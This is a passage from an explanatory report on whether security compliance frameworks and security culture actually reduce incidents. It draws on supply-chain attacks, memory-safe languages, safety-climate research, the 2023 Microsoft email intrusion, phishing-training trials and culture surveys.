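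- In 2013 a volunteer contributed a feature to Log4j, a widely used program for keeping logs, that accidentally contained a serious flaw. The project's developers reviewed and accepted it, and nobody reported the flaw to them until 2021.
- Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool, and added a hidden way in. A Microsoft developer investigating poor performance discovered it in March 2024.

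The researchers used 106 reports on the SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils attacks to identify 114 techniques the attackers used, then matched these with 73 tasks recommended by ten frameworks. NIST's framework contained 51% of the tasks that would have helped against the SolarWinds attack, 53% for Log4j and 59% for XZ Utils. The ten frameworks together contained about 90%.

None of them included three useful tasks: supporting open-source projects with money or staff, scanning development systems for suspicious files and changes, and arranging in advance to share information with partners during an attack. Supporting open-source projects might have helped XZ Utils, where other accounts, probably controlled by the attackers, pressed an overstretched maintainer to give Jia Tan more authority. But this task is an odd fit for a company's checklist, because if one company pays for the support, every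 other user benefits too.

Hamer and colleagues conclude that software would remain vulnerable even if its makers performed every recommended task. Their ranking of the tasks is more informative, with three ordinary security measures at the top: restricting access by role, monitoring systems, and controlling traffic at the network's boundary. NIST's framework contained none of the top five tasks, although many companies do some of them to meet other standards.

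The ranking scores each task by multiplying the number of attacks it helps against by the number of techniques it counters. Restricting access scored 90 and multi-factor authentication scored 4. These scores can mislead because a defender can stop an attack by blocking any one step the attacker can't do without, so a control that reliably blocks one essential step is worth more than one that slightly hinders thirty steps.

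The matches also depend on judgement. The researchers used four methods, including asking a language model, and generally accepted a match if three methods agreed. They did not test whether any task would have stopped an attack.

Some recommended tasks can help the attacker. Under NIST's framework, software makers should give customers a way to check that nobody has tampered with a release, such as a digital signature. SolarWinds signed the infected versions itself, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. In the XZ Utils case, the attacker was a maintainer, so a rule that a maintainer must approve every change would have made the attacker one of the people who could approve changes.

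### A record of what companies do

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) records which security activities companies perform, but it doesn't by itself show whether those activities make software safer. It is based on years of studying real companies. Zahan and colleagues described it as having 122 activities grouped into 12 practices. A company can use it to compare itself with others and see what it hasn't tried.

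But BSIMM records how common an activity is, not what happens to the companies that perform it. A similar survey in 1995 would have made the old password rules look like good practice because so many organisations enforced them. The word "maturity" in BSIMM's name can also suggest that a company that performs more activities is more secure, which is the claim that needs testing.

BSIMM could help researchers test whether secure-development processes produce safer software. They would need to follow the participating companies for several years and compare changes in the companies' security activities with changes in their vulnerabilities, adjusting for how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities.

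### Compliance without enthusiasm

Companies may gain little from these processes because they do only what the rules require. At the July 2025 summit of US government agencies, which Hamer and colleagues recorded without naming the speakers, participants said that compliance had greatly improved security but did not motivate people. Their main example was the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Government requirements had led many suppliers to produce these lists, but some provided only partial ones, or said that they used open-source software without saying which. One participant reported that some companies had made their projects open source to avoid attesting to how they built them.

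Participants preferred to motivate people by connecting security to things they already care about. They also liked "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into practice systems, because these help people think like criminals. They expected any cultural change to be slow and complained that there is no good way to measure harm.

These 12 people oversee or buy software for the government, so their support for requirements is unsurprising. They gave no figures showing that compliance had improved security or that contests would. But their two main opinions are consistent, because a rule can make a careless supplier do something it would otherwise skip without making anyone there want to do it properly.

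Motivation may not be enough either. For *DASP* (2022), Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues interviewed 28 software practitioners using a theory that people need ability and opportunity, as well as motivation, to act. A developer who believes in code review but has two hours to review 5,000 lines will probably approve them, much as a developer who doesn't care would.

### Making the mistake impossible

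Some methods depend less on what developers know or want. Many serious flaws are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. In the older languages C and C++, avoiding these errors is mostly up to the programmer. Rust, a newer language, has automatic checks that prevent most programs with these errors from being built.

Around 2019, Google began moving new Android code to Rust and other memory-safe languages, while mostly leaving the old code alone. According to figures from Google's security team, memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the drop in share was not simply due to an increase in other flaws.

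According to Google, changing only new code had such a large effect because most vulnerabilities are in recent code, as people gradually find and fix those in older code. Suppose that half the remaining flaws in a piece of code disappear every two years. If a company stops adding new ones, only a quarter will be left after four years, even if nobody rewrites the old code.

In November 2025 Google reported that it had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code. The true difference is probably smaller, because people have had less time to search the Rust code. But that alone is unlikely to explain a 5,000-fold gap, and the way Rust prevents these errors is well understood. Google's figures are therefore more convincing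 than Microsoft's, although both companies were reporting on themselves.

Google also found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and that it had to undo larger ones about a quarter as often. Most security measures slow developers down somewhat, which gives them a reason to adopt the measures only symbolically. Developers can't adopt Rust just by ticking a box, although they can switch off some of its checks in code marked "unsafe".

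A required process can include choosing a programming language. The draft by Booth and colleagues suggests that companies compare the risks of different languages and recommend or require the safer ones, but this is only an example, and a company can follow the framework without doing it. A process that makes developers' code safer by default may be worth more than several that ask developers to be careful, but an auditor who counts completed practices will miss this difference.

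Memory-safe languages have limits too, because they don't prevent design flaws or deliberate backdoors. Log4j is written in Java, which already prevented most memory-safety errors. It worked as designed, but the design let it fetch and run code from an address that an attacker could supply. Rust also would not have stopped Jia Tan, a maintainer of XZ Utils, from adding a backdoor to it.

### What AI found in well-reviewed code

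In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its developers' careful security reviews. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without revealing the problem. Three months earlier, a single release of the encryption library OpenSSL had fixed twelve flaws, all of which the start-up AISLE had found using AI.

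The FFmpeg case is a real example of the argument Yudkowsky made with the one-kilobyte program.

These discoveries show that years of expert review can miss serious flaws, so a company should not treat the claim that many people have looked at code as strong evidence that it is safe. That claim is also often untrue. One participant at the July 2025 summit said that nobody is really reviewing open-source code.

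OpenBSD might have had many more flaws without the earlier reviews. A model that searches code after people have reviewed it can find only the flaws they missed, so its findings don't show how many flaws the reviewers caught.

AI could help measure how well a review process works if companies used it earlier, when code is new. Suppose reviewers and a model examine the same new code separately. The reviewers find 80 flaws and the model finds 50, including 40 that the reviewers also found. The reviewers caught 40 of the model's 50, which suggests that they catch about 80% of all flaws. The code would then contain about 100 flaws. The reviewers and the model found 90 between them, so about ten would remain. This estimate assumes that flaws that are hard for people to find are no harder than average for the model. If both tend to find the easy ones, more than ten will remain.

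Finding a flaw also protects nobody until people install the fix, and attackers can use AI to search the same code. The npm projects for which Zahan and Williams had data kept using a vulnerable dependency for an average of about three years after a fix became available.

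## Does a stronger culture lead to fewer incidents?

A claim about culture has to pass the same tests as a claim about compliance, though people who favour culture tend to count disappointing results from a required process as evidence for their side. Safety researchers have come closest to running those tests. They find that workplaces where staff say safety is a priority have somewhat fewer injuries, though part of the reason may be that injuries change what staff say. Security researchers have rarely compared culture with real incidents, so the argument for security culture relies heavily on famous failures, such as the 2023 theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft.

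### What staff surveys predict

Researchers can't observe a culture directly, so they usually survey staff about the safety climate and compare the answers with injury records. In 2009 Christian and colleagues pooled 90 studies of workplace safety. They found a correlation of −0.39 between an organisation's safety climate and its accidents and injuries (reported in Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*).

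A correlation of −1 would mean that injuries fall in perfect step as climate improves, and 0 would mean no link. At −0.39, if two workplaces are picked at random, the one with the better climate will have fewer injuries about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. Differences in climate account for about 15% of the variation in injuries. The survey is therefore useful, but a safety manager who relied on it alone would often be wrong.

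The link is much weaker for individuals. Researchers found a correlation of only −0.14 between each worker's opinion of the climate and that worker's own injuries. Opinions vary with personality, and luck has a lot to do with which member of a careless team gets hurt.

These figures don't separate the value of culture from that of process, because researchers define safety climate as what staff think of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. A factory with good procedures should score well partly because of those procedures. In the 2009 meta-analysis, injuries had a correlation of −0.38 with the perceived quality of a group's safety systems and −0.36 with management's perceived commitment to safety. Each correlation comes from only three samples, but they give no reason to think that commitment matters more than systems.

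### Injuries also change the climate

Many of the early studies surveyed workers and then looked up injuries from the months before the survey. A worker who has just seen a colleague lose a finger will probably rate the workplace's safety lower, so these studies may have measured the effect of injuries on safety climate.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated the studies by whether climate or injuries came first. The correlation between climate and later injuries was −0.24 (11 samples, 448 groups), and the correlation between injuries and later climate was −0.29 (10 samples, 251 groups). They concluded that injuries predict climate better than the reverse. With so few groups, however, the difference could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to say that the two links are about equally strong.

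Even the studies that measured safety climate before injuries don't show that climate prevents injuries. Suppose a factory has an unguarded saw. It injures people this year, so workers give safety a low rating, and it injures more people next year because nobody has fitted a guard. The low rating would predict next year's injuries even though the climate caused none of them.

This could explain most of the result. If injury rates in one year correlated at 0.8 with those in the next, and climate had no effect of its own, the −0.29 link from injuries to climate would produce a correlation of about −0.23 between climate and later injuries, nearly all of the −0.24 found in the studies. If the year-to-year correlation were only 0.5, it would produce about −0.15, leaving more for climate to explain. To tell which is right, researchers need to compare workplaces that had similar injury rates before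 the survey.

Climate could also work indirectly. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which a group's climate predicted its members' later motivation, which influenced how safely they behaved. Safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year, but climate itself did not. A real but weak indirect effect might produce this result. If climate correlated with behaviour at 0.5, and behaviour with accidents at −0.3, climate would correlate with accidents at only −0.15. A study would need about 350 groups to have a good chance of detecting that.

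The link also varies widely between settings. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate may not predict fewer injuries. The correlation was weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period, so a company's staff survey from two years ago deserves little trust now.

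Underreporting probably makes climate look less useful than it is. According to a US government audit that Beus and colleagues cite, employees may leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries unreported, partly because they fear being disciplined or losing a bonus. If people are more afraid to report injuries where the climate is bad, the worst workplaces will look safer than they are, just as firms with poor monitoring record fewer breaches.

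### Culture surveys at US nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a more useful comparison for AI security than ordinary factory work, because the accident people fear most is extremely rare. Morrow and colleagues surveyed 2,876 people at 63 US nuclear sites in the summer of 2010, covering 97% of the country's operating plants. They compared each site's average survey score with 11 measures of its performance in both 2010 and 2011.

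Sites with better scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns. The correlation was −0.37 in the year of the survey and −0.27 in the next. Of the 22 comparisons using the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45.

Some of the performance measures come close to measuring culture itself. For example, one counts the faults that government inspectors attributed to broader weaknesses, such as poor decision-making or failure to fix known problems. An inspector who thinks a plant has a bad culture may be more likely to attribute a fault to a broader weakness. Shutdowns and chemical impurities in the plant's systems depend less on an inspector's judgment, and both were linked to the survey scores in both years.

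The overall score had no significant link with the rate of staff accidents. In 2010 the correlation was almost exactly zero. In 2011 it was −0.25, about the same as in Beus and colleagues' meta-analysis, but it fell just short of significance. A study of 63 sites would fail to detect a true correlation of that size about half the time, so the nuclear results don't settle whether there is a link with injuries.

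The survey's separate parts are more informative than its total. "Questioning attitude", which includes promptly reporting problems, resembles a security mindset. Sites that scored higher on it had fewer complaints to the regulator in both years and fewer staff accidents in 2011. "Personal responsibility for safety" averaged 6.54 out of 7 and predicted little. Nearly everyone, including people at badly run plants, agrees that safety is their responsibility.

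But the researchers tested nine parts against many outcomes, so some of the striking results will be flukes. Ratings of training quality correlated at −0.46 with shutdowns in 2010, one of the strongest correlations in the study, but at only −0.09 the following year. Morrow and colleagues say that a single survey can't show that culture causes performance.

Every plant in the study also had to follow the same federal safety rules. The results suggest that culture may make a difference among organisations that already have extensive procedures and inspectors. They don't show how a plant with a good culture and few procedures would perform, which nobody is likely to test.

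### Security studies rarely use real incidents

Security researchers often ask employees about their colleagues' attitudes and whether those same employees follow security policy, or intend to. Gren and Feldt cite a meta-analysis from this line of work, in which norms and attitudes predicted compliance. People who want to seem careful will give flattering answers to both sets of questions, which creates a correlation even if the answers are false.

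According to Morrow and colleagues, earlier meta-analyses imply that safety culture accounts for 18% to 37% of the variation in employees' mostly self-reported safety behaviour, but only 5% to 15% of the variation in accidents and injuries. If security is similar, a culture survey may predict breaches only slightly, even when it predicts self-reported behaviour well.

Few studies have used incidents as the outcome. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) mentions one by Kweon and colleagues, which covered 7,089 organisations in Korea, a large sample for this field. It found that organisations that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. But the study measured training time rather than culture, and a company that pays for more training probably also pays for more security staff, which might itself reduce incidents. The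 study of US hospitals by Angst and colleagues also used real breaches, but it used those same breaches to infer which hospitals had adopted security only symbolically.

The evidence that culture prevents breaches is weaker than the evidence for compliance. Researchers have at least compared particular controls, such as switching off unneeded services, with insurance claims, but there is no comparable body of work on culture.

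### How China's hackers read US officials' email

People who argue that a stronger culture leads to fewer incidents often cite the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and outside experts that investigated major security incidents. It called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and in need of an overhaul.

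In May and June 2023, a hacking group that the Board linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The hackers did not need passwords because they had a secret key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. When a user logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is, and sign it with a key like this one. Anyone who has the key can make tokens for any account it covers. The hackers' key should not have worked for government email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made some systems accept tokens signed with a consumer key.

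Several earlier decisions had made this possible:

- Microsoft replaced its consumer signing keys by hand, and infrequently. It stopped doing so in 2021, after the manual process contributed to a major outage. The 2016 key, which was due for retirement that March, stayed valid.
- It had automated the replacement of keys for business accounts and meant to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not done so by 2023. Nor did it have an alarm to tell staff that a key was too old.
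- In 2020 it bought a company called Affirmed Networks and gave one of its engineers access to Microsoft's network from a laptop that, Microsoft believes, the same hackers had already compromised. They used this access to get into the network in 2021. Microsoft suspects they stole the key then but has no specific evidence.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security team had written its own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The team investigated the alert even though the rule had raised false alarms before, and a less curious team might have ignored it. But the rule relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence, so without that licence even a curious team would not have received the alert.

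In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the hackers had probably got the key from a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. At the time of the review, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

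### Does "culture" explain the failure?

Blaming a breach on bad culture is circular if the breach is the only evidence that the culture was bad. Some of the Cyber Safety Review Board's seven reasons for its verdict on Microsoft's culture have this problem. The first two are the series of avoidable errors that let the hackers in and Microsoft's failure to notice the intrusion. The seventh, the importance of Microsoft's products, is a good reason for the company to have an excellent culture but not evidence about the culture it had.

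Other parts of the Board's case are stronger because they don't depend on the hackers' success. Microsoft stopped replacing keys after an outage and left work on automating the replacements unfinished for two years. Anyone who examined that decision in 2022 could have concluded that the company was putting reliability ahead of security. Microsoft also left a false statement uncorrected for months, which is further evidence of its priorities.

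The Board also compared Microsoft with its competitors. Investigators linked the same hackers to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google responded by rebuilding its login systems. It now records most of the tokens it issues, so that it can reject any it did not create, and it replaces keys automatically where possible. Amazon and Oracle had also designed their systems to limit what a thief could do with a stolen credential. Such protections were therefore practical, and the 2009 campaign had given Microsoft years of warning.

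The Board's review doesn't show that Microsoft's competitors had better cultures. Google rebuilt its systems after hackers had broken into them, so the experience of a breach may explain the difference as well as culture does. The Board also studied Microsoft's failures in much more depth than any other company's. A similar review of another large company might have found abandoned projects and old keys there too.

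Incentives offer another explanation. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but they can't see the age of a signing key. Microsoft also charged extra for detailed logs. A manager could make all of these decisions without being careless about security, by responding to what customers complained about and paid for. If that is what happened, speeches about culture would do little compared with changing what managers gain or lose from such decisions.

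"Culture" is still a useful word if it names something that connects the separate mistakes and predicts new ones. The Board noted that Russian hackers had got into Microsoft's corporate email in a separate attack, which the company disclosed in January 2024. That breach fits the theory that Microsoft had a general problem, although a company that so many governments want to hack would probably suffer some breaches whatever its culture.

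Microsoft's history also suggests that culture does not provide lasting protection. In 2002 Bill Gates told all staff to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features when they could not do both. The Board concluded that Microsoft had since "drifted away from this ethos". Microsoft's compulsory secure-development process survived the drift, which is some evidence for putting security practices in writing, but it was not enough to prevent the theft.

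Government standards had not made up for the weakness either, and a provider that fully complied with them might have had some of the same gaps. The Board asked NIST to update its catalogue of controls to deal better with attacks on cloud login systems, and recommended updating the programme that approves cloud services for government use.

### What Microsoft did next

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board published its findings. The Board wanted the chief executive and directors to oversee such efforts themselves, publish a plan with deadlines, and consider delaying new features until security had improved.

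In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had done 22 years earlier. This time the company also tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. In September 2024 Microsoft reported that it was replacing its signing keys automatically and storing them in dedicated hardware. By April 2025 it was using one standard piece of software to check 90% of the login tokens for its own applications. These changes address the specific weaknesses the hackers had used.

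The record for 2025 is mixed. In July, attackers broke into hundreds of servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fix for the underlying flaws proved incomplete. The same month, a Dutch researcher, Dirk-jan Mollema, reported that an old Microsoft system failed to check which customer certain tokens came from. An attacker could have used this flaw, which was similar to the one from 2023, to take control of almost any organisation's Microsoft accounts. Microsoft fixed it within days and said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

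It isn't clear from this evidence whether the culture changed. Both flaws were in older products, and a company that has started to take security seriously will still have decades of old code. Microsoft's progress reports are mostly counts of things it has done, so they are self-reported, process-based evidence. An outside review would be more convincing, but the US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

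### Training 19,789 hospital staff to spot fake emails

Companies that want a better security culture usually begin with training. Many send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. Ho and colleagues tested this on 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, over eight months in 2023.

The researchers randomly divided employees into five groups and sent everyone one of ten fake emails each month. In four of the groups, employees who clicked received a lesson, and each group got a different kind. The lesson was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, and it was either a page to read or an interactive exercise. Employees in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error message.

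On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Failure rates varied far more with the choice of email. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while nearly 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

An improvement of 1.7 percentage points makes little difference to an attacker who can email many people. Suppose each employee has a 10% chance of clicking without training and an 8.3% chance with it. If an attacker emails 20 employees, the chance of at least one click is 88% without training and 82% with it.

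The effect was small partly because few people received much training. Employees saw a lesson only if they clicked on a phishing email, and in a typical month about 10% did. More than half of the visits to the training page lasted less than ten seconds. People who completed the interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may already have been more conscientious. The trial is strong evidence against delivering training this way, but weaker evidence that people can't learn to recognise phishing.

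Employees also had to take a longer security course every year. Those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long ago. This comparison was not randomised. Everyone in it had taken the course at some point, so it would not have detected a small but permanent benefit. But earlier research suggests that within a few months people forget most of what they learn from such courses.

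In a 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, Lain and colleagues also found no benefit from training people after they clicked on a simulated phishing email, and some sign that it made them more likely to click again. Several studies that reported improvements had no untrained group for comparison, so failure rates could have fallen just because the later test emails were easier to spot.

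All of these trials measured clicks rather than break-ins. Click rates are also in some ways a poor measure of culture, because an employee who clicks and immediately tells the security team may help the company more than one who ignores the email and says nothing.

### Changing incentives and defaults

There is better evidence that managers can change a safety climate by changing what supervisors do. In an experiment published in 2002, the psychologist Dov Zohar gave some supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety, based on interviews with those workers. The supervisors' managers saw the same figures. These supervisors' groups had fewer minor injuries, wore earplugs more often and rated the safety climate higher than groups whose supervisors got no feedback. The experiment can't show whether the improved climate prevented the injuries or closer supervision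 did so directly, but the difference may not matter much to a company deciding what to do.

A security team could copy this fairly easily by asking engineers each week whether their manager had discussed a security problem with them, and reporting the answers to the manager's boss. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would reduce breaches.

In a later, smaller study by Lain and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues summarise, employees who were emailed a warning of consequences if they failed another phishing test did as well afterwards as those who received training. This suggests that the training worked mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. But fear of discipline is one reason workers don't report injuries, so a company that punished people for clicking could end up with fewer reports of real attacks.

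Incentives are more promising when they come with independent checks, as they did for the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Changing a default can have a large effect without persuading anyone. In 2021 Google turned on two-step login for more than 150 million users who had not asked for it, and reported that half as many of these accounts were compromised afterwards. Google was reporting on its own product and gave few details, and ordinary users face weaker attackers than an AI developer does. Still, the reported effect was much larger than that of the phishing lessons, and users had to do almost nothing.

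Culture still matters when security depends on defaults, because somebody has to choose the defaults. Microsoft had already built automatic key replacement for its business customers, but the company needed managers who thought extending it to consumer accounts was worth the engineers' time. A security culture may matter most in a few decisions like this, made by people who will never receive a simulated phishing email.

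## How can an organisation measure its security culture?

An organisation can survey its staff about security, interview and observe them, or examine records of what they did when security got in the way of other work. Surveys are the cheapest method, but they capture only what people are willing to write down. A 2003 survey on the Norwegian oil platform Snorre Alpha gave a favourable picture of its safety culture, and the next year the platform narrowly escaped disaster.

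### Two security questionnaires

The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q) has 63 statements about everyday subjects such as passwords, email and reporting incidents. For each subject, the statements cover what employees know about the rules, what they think of them, and what they say they do. The password statements, for example, cover whether employees think the rules let them reuse a social media password at work, whether they consider that safe, and whether they do it.

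Parsons, McCormac and colleagues, in *The Development of the Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire*, examined results from 500 Australian employees. Attitudes to the rules accounted for far more of the variation in self-reported behaviour than knowledge of the rules did. The employees reported both their attitudes and their behaviour, but if attitudes matter as much for actual behaviour, a company will gain little by teaching staff rules they think are pointless.

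Parsons, Calic and colleagues (2017) gave the questionnaire to 112 university students who also took part in a laboratory phishing experiment. Students with higher questionnaire scores did better in the experiment. This is good evidence that the answers reflect how people behave, though students in a laboratory aren't under pressure from deadlines or a boss.

McCormac, Calic and colleagues (2016) found in *Test-retest reliability and internal consistency* that people also give similar answers when they take the questionnaire twice. But people can make themselves look better than they are both times, so the researchers tried out three "over-claiming" items to detect this. Such items usually ask about something that doesn't exist, so anyone who claims to know it well is probably exaggerating elsewhere too.

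The Information Security Culture Assessment, developed by Adéle da Veiga and colleagues in South Africa, is meant to measure the organisation, whereas the HAIS-Q measures individuals. Staff state how far they agree with statements on ten topics, including leadership, trust and security policies. One statement asks whether they accept some inconvenience to protect important information. In *An approach to information security culture change*, da Veiga uses the results to decide what a company should work on next.

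*Achieving a Security Culture* describes this assessment as validated. In this field, this usually means that researchers have checked statistically whether answers to questions on the same topic rise and fall together, not whether companies with high scores have fewer breaches.

Few questionnaires have passed even the statistical check. *Understanding And Measuring Information Security Culture* found only two research models that had led to a reliable and valid questionnaire, one of them by da Veiga and a co-author. Orehek and Petrič later reviewed the scales in use and found that they vary greatly in content and breadth. Two companies that both report a culture score of 80% may therefore have measured quite different things.

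Companies also tend to read too much into a rising score. Dornheim and Zarnekow (2024), in *Determining cybersecurity culture maturity and deriving verifiable improvement measures*, describe a first survey that identified three weak areas and a second that, in their view, proved those areas had improved. They may have, but the lowest scores in one survey tend to rise in the next even when nothing changes. Suppose a company's true score is 3.5 in each of ten areas, and chance typically moves each result up or down by 0.2. The three lowest results in the first survey will average about 3.3. In the next survey the same three areas will average about 3.5, and the company will attribute the rise to the training it ran in between.

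### Do the members of a team agree?

A culture is something people share, so an average score isn't enough to show that one exists. Researchers often check for agreement with this formula:

*r* = 1 − *s*² / *σ*²

Here *s*² is the variance of a team's answers, which measures how widely they spread, and *σ*² is the variance we would expect if everyone answered at random. On a scale from 1 to 5, random answers average 3 and lie 2, 1, 0, 1 or 2 points away from it. Averaging the squares of those distances gives *σ*² = (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2. If everyone agrees, *s*² is 0 and *r* is 1, and if the answers are as spread out as random ones, *r* is 0.

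Suppose that two teams of nine engineers rate the statement "My manager would delay a launch to fix a security problem":

| Team | Answers | Mean | *s*² | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 1, 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 3 | −0.5 |

A company that reported only the means would think the teams were identical. Team A's 0.75 is above 0.7, a common rough threshold for agreement. Team B's result is negative because its answers are more scattered than random ones would be, and researchers usually treat a negative result as zero. Team B doesn't have a shared culture on this point. Its two low scores deserve more attention than its six high ones, because they might come from the only two people who have ever asked for a delay.

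The result depends heavily on what counts as random answering. Many employees avoid the bottom of the scale out of politeness. If careless respondents would choose only 3, 4 or 5, *σ*² is about 0.67 instead of 2, and Team A's agreement falls from 0.75 to 0.25 for the same answers.

Agreement isn't always a sign of a good security culture either. Nine people would agree perfectly if they all answered 1, or if their manager had told them all to answer 5.

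The formula also makes it harder to keep answers anonymous. A company should calculate it for each team, because the people who guard the model weights may have very different habits from the people who run the website. But if only five people guard the weights, their manager can probably guess who gave a score of 1, and the five know this when they fill in the form.

### Snorre Alpha

In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared a 2003 survey on Snorre Alpha with the reports of two investigations into a 2004 incident there. The survey suggested a healthy safety culture, but the investigators found serious weaknesses.

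On 28 November 2004, workers were pulling tubing out of a damaged well to reuse part of it. The movement sucked up gas from below, which escaped through the seabed and bubbled up through the sea under the platform. According to Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A*, 181 of the 216 people on board left by helicopter. The other 35 stayed, mixed heavy mud and pumped it down the well until the pressure fell to zero the next morning.

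Norway's petroleum safety regulator concluded that "only chance and favourable circumstances" had prevented a major accident. It identified 28 failures to meet its regulations, the earliest more than a year old. Statoil (now Equinor), the operator, was fined 80 million kroner, then the largest fine for a Norwegian company. A further study for Statoil, summarised in Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), found unclear responsibilities and poor understanding of risky operations. It also found that "professional objections and critical questions have not been sufficiently welcomed".

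A survey might easily miss that last problem, because people who have learned not to raise objections at work have little reason to raise them on a form.

But the survey may also have accurately described the people who took it. Of the 28 failures, 21 happened on land while Statoil was planning the work, and seven on the platform. If mainly platform staff answered, their favourable opinions would be weak evidence of the planners' habits. An AI company could make the same mistake by surveying its engineers and leaving out the executives who set launch dates.

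A survey from 2003 could also have been out of date by the time of the blowout. Statoil took over the platform on 1 January that year, and found in its analysis that later changes to the organisation had left people unsure who was responsible for what.

The investigators also had the benefit of hindsight, although Statoil said it had reviewed other parts of the company without finding similar weaknesses.

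The rescue shows how hard it is to score behaviour. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame the loss of control on a culture that put business performance first, but also point out that the crew broke several safety rules to regain control. For example, the crew restored the main power while gas was still in the sea around them. Counting broken rules as a measure of culture would have given the crew a worse score for steps they took to save the platform.

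### A survey a few weeks before an accident

*'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports a second test, a 2013 survey of a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. Weeks after the survey, one of the squadron's helicopters struck a light post while taxiing.

Their survey was more careful than most. Each of its 28 questions offered five descriptions of life in the squadron, worded neutrally and listed in random order, and respondents chose the closest. Each description matched a rung on a "ladder" of cultures, but respondents couldn't see which. The ladder runs from "pathological", where people care mainly about not getting caught, to "generative", where safety is part of everything they do.

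In a survey discussed by Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, a squadron scored well on openness, on balancing safety against the mission, and on awareness of its members' own limits. Accident investigators later reported that a co-pilot in the squadron had noticed a light post and decided not to mention it, and that the crew had become distracted and irritated and had not used the standard radio calls. The researchers concluded that the survey had predicted safety inversely, since qualities it had rated as mature were among the causes of the accident.

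One accident can't show whether high scores predict accidents. That would require comparing accident rates in squadrons with high scores and squadrons with low ones. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members answered, and they did so anonymously, so the crew may not have been among them. The researchers also had to match each of the investigators' findings to a rung, and they put some ordinary lapses, such as watching a tent flap in the wind from the rotors, on the lowest rung.

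The survey did contain a warning. The most common answer to one question, chosen by 39% of respondents, was that nothing changes after somebody writes a safety report. A similar accident had happened three years earlier. The squadron's commander would have learned more from the answer about safety reports than from the survey's overall results.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues used the most common answer to each question instead of the mean, because they see culture as what most of a group shares. However, the most common answer can be reassuring even when many respondents describe a real problem. On one question about breaking rules, 45% chose a description in which crews do so only for safety, while 32% chose one in which people also do it for operational advantage.

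Both cases show that a good survey score is weak evidence about any particular organisation. Surveys can still be useful, since scores have a modest link with injuries across many workplaces.

### Interviews and observation

Interviewers can test survey answers by asking for examples. An engineer who ticks "agree" beside "I feel able to challenge unsafe decisions" may struggle to describe the last time they challenged one and what their manager said.

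Questionnaires and interviews can give different results in the same organisation. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes a 2010 assessment of Norway's rail administration that used both. The interview answers differed from the questionnaire answers, and Rolfsen concluded that questionnaires alone are not enough.

The nuclear industry has the most developed version of this approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends combining surveys, interviews, focus groups, observation and document review. Assessors describe the culture they find before comparing it with the one the organisation should have. This order makes it harder to look only for evidence that fits a list of desirable traits. The agency has published a similar method for nuclear security. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2009) also expects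 operators to evaluate regularly whether their organisation is suitable for running a nuclear site safely.

At an AI company, an assessor could sit in on the meeting where staff decide whether to launch a model, then ask the most junior person there what they had wanted to say. The assessor could also ask an engineer to show the last request for access to the model's weights and explain why the second approver agreed to it.

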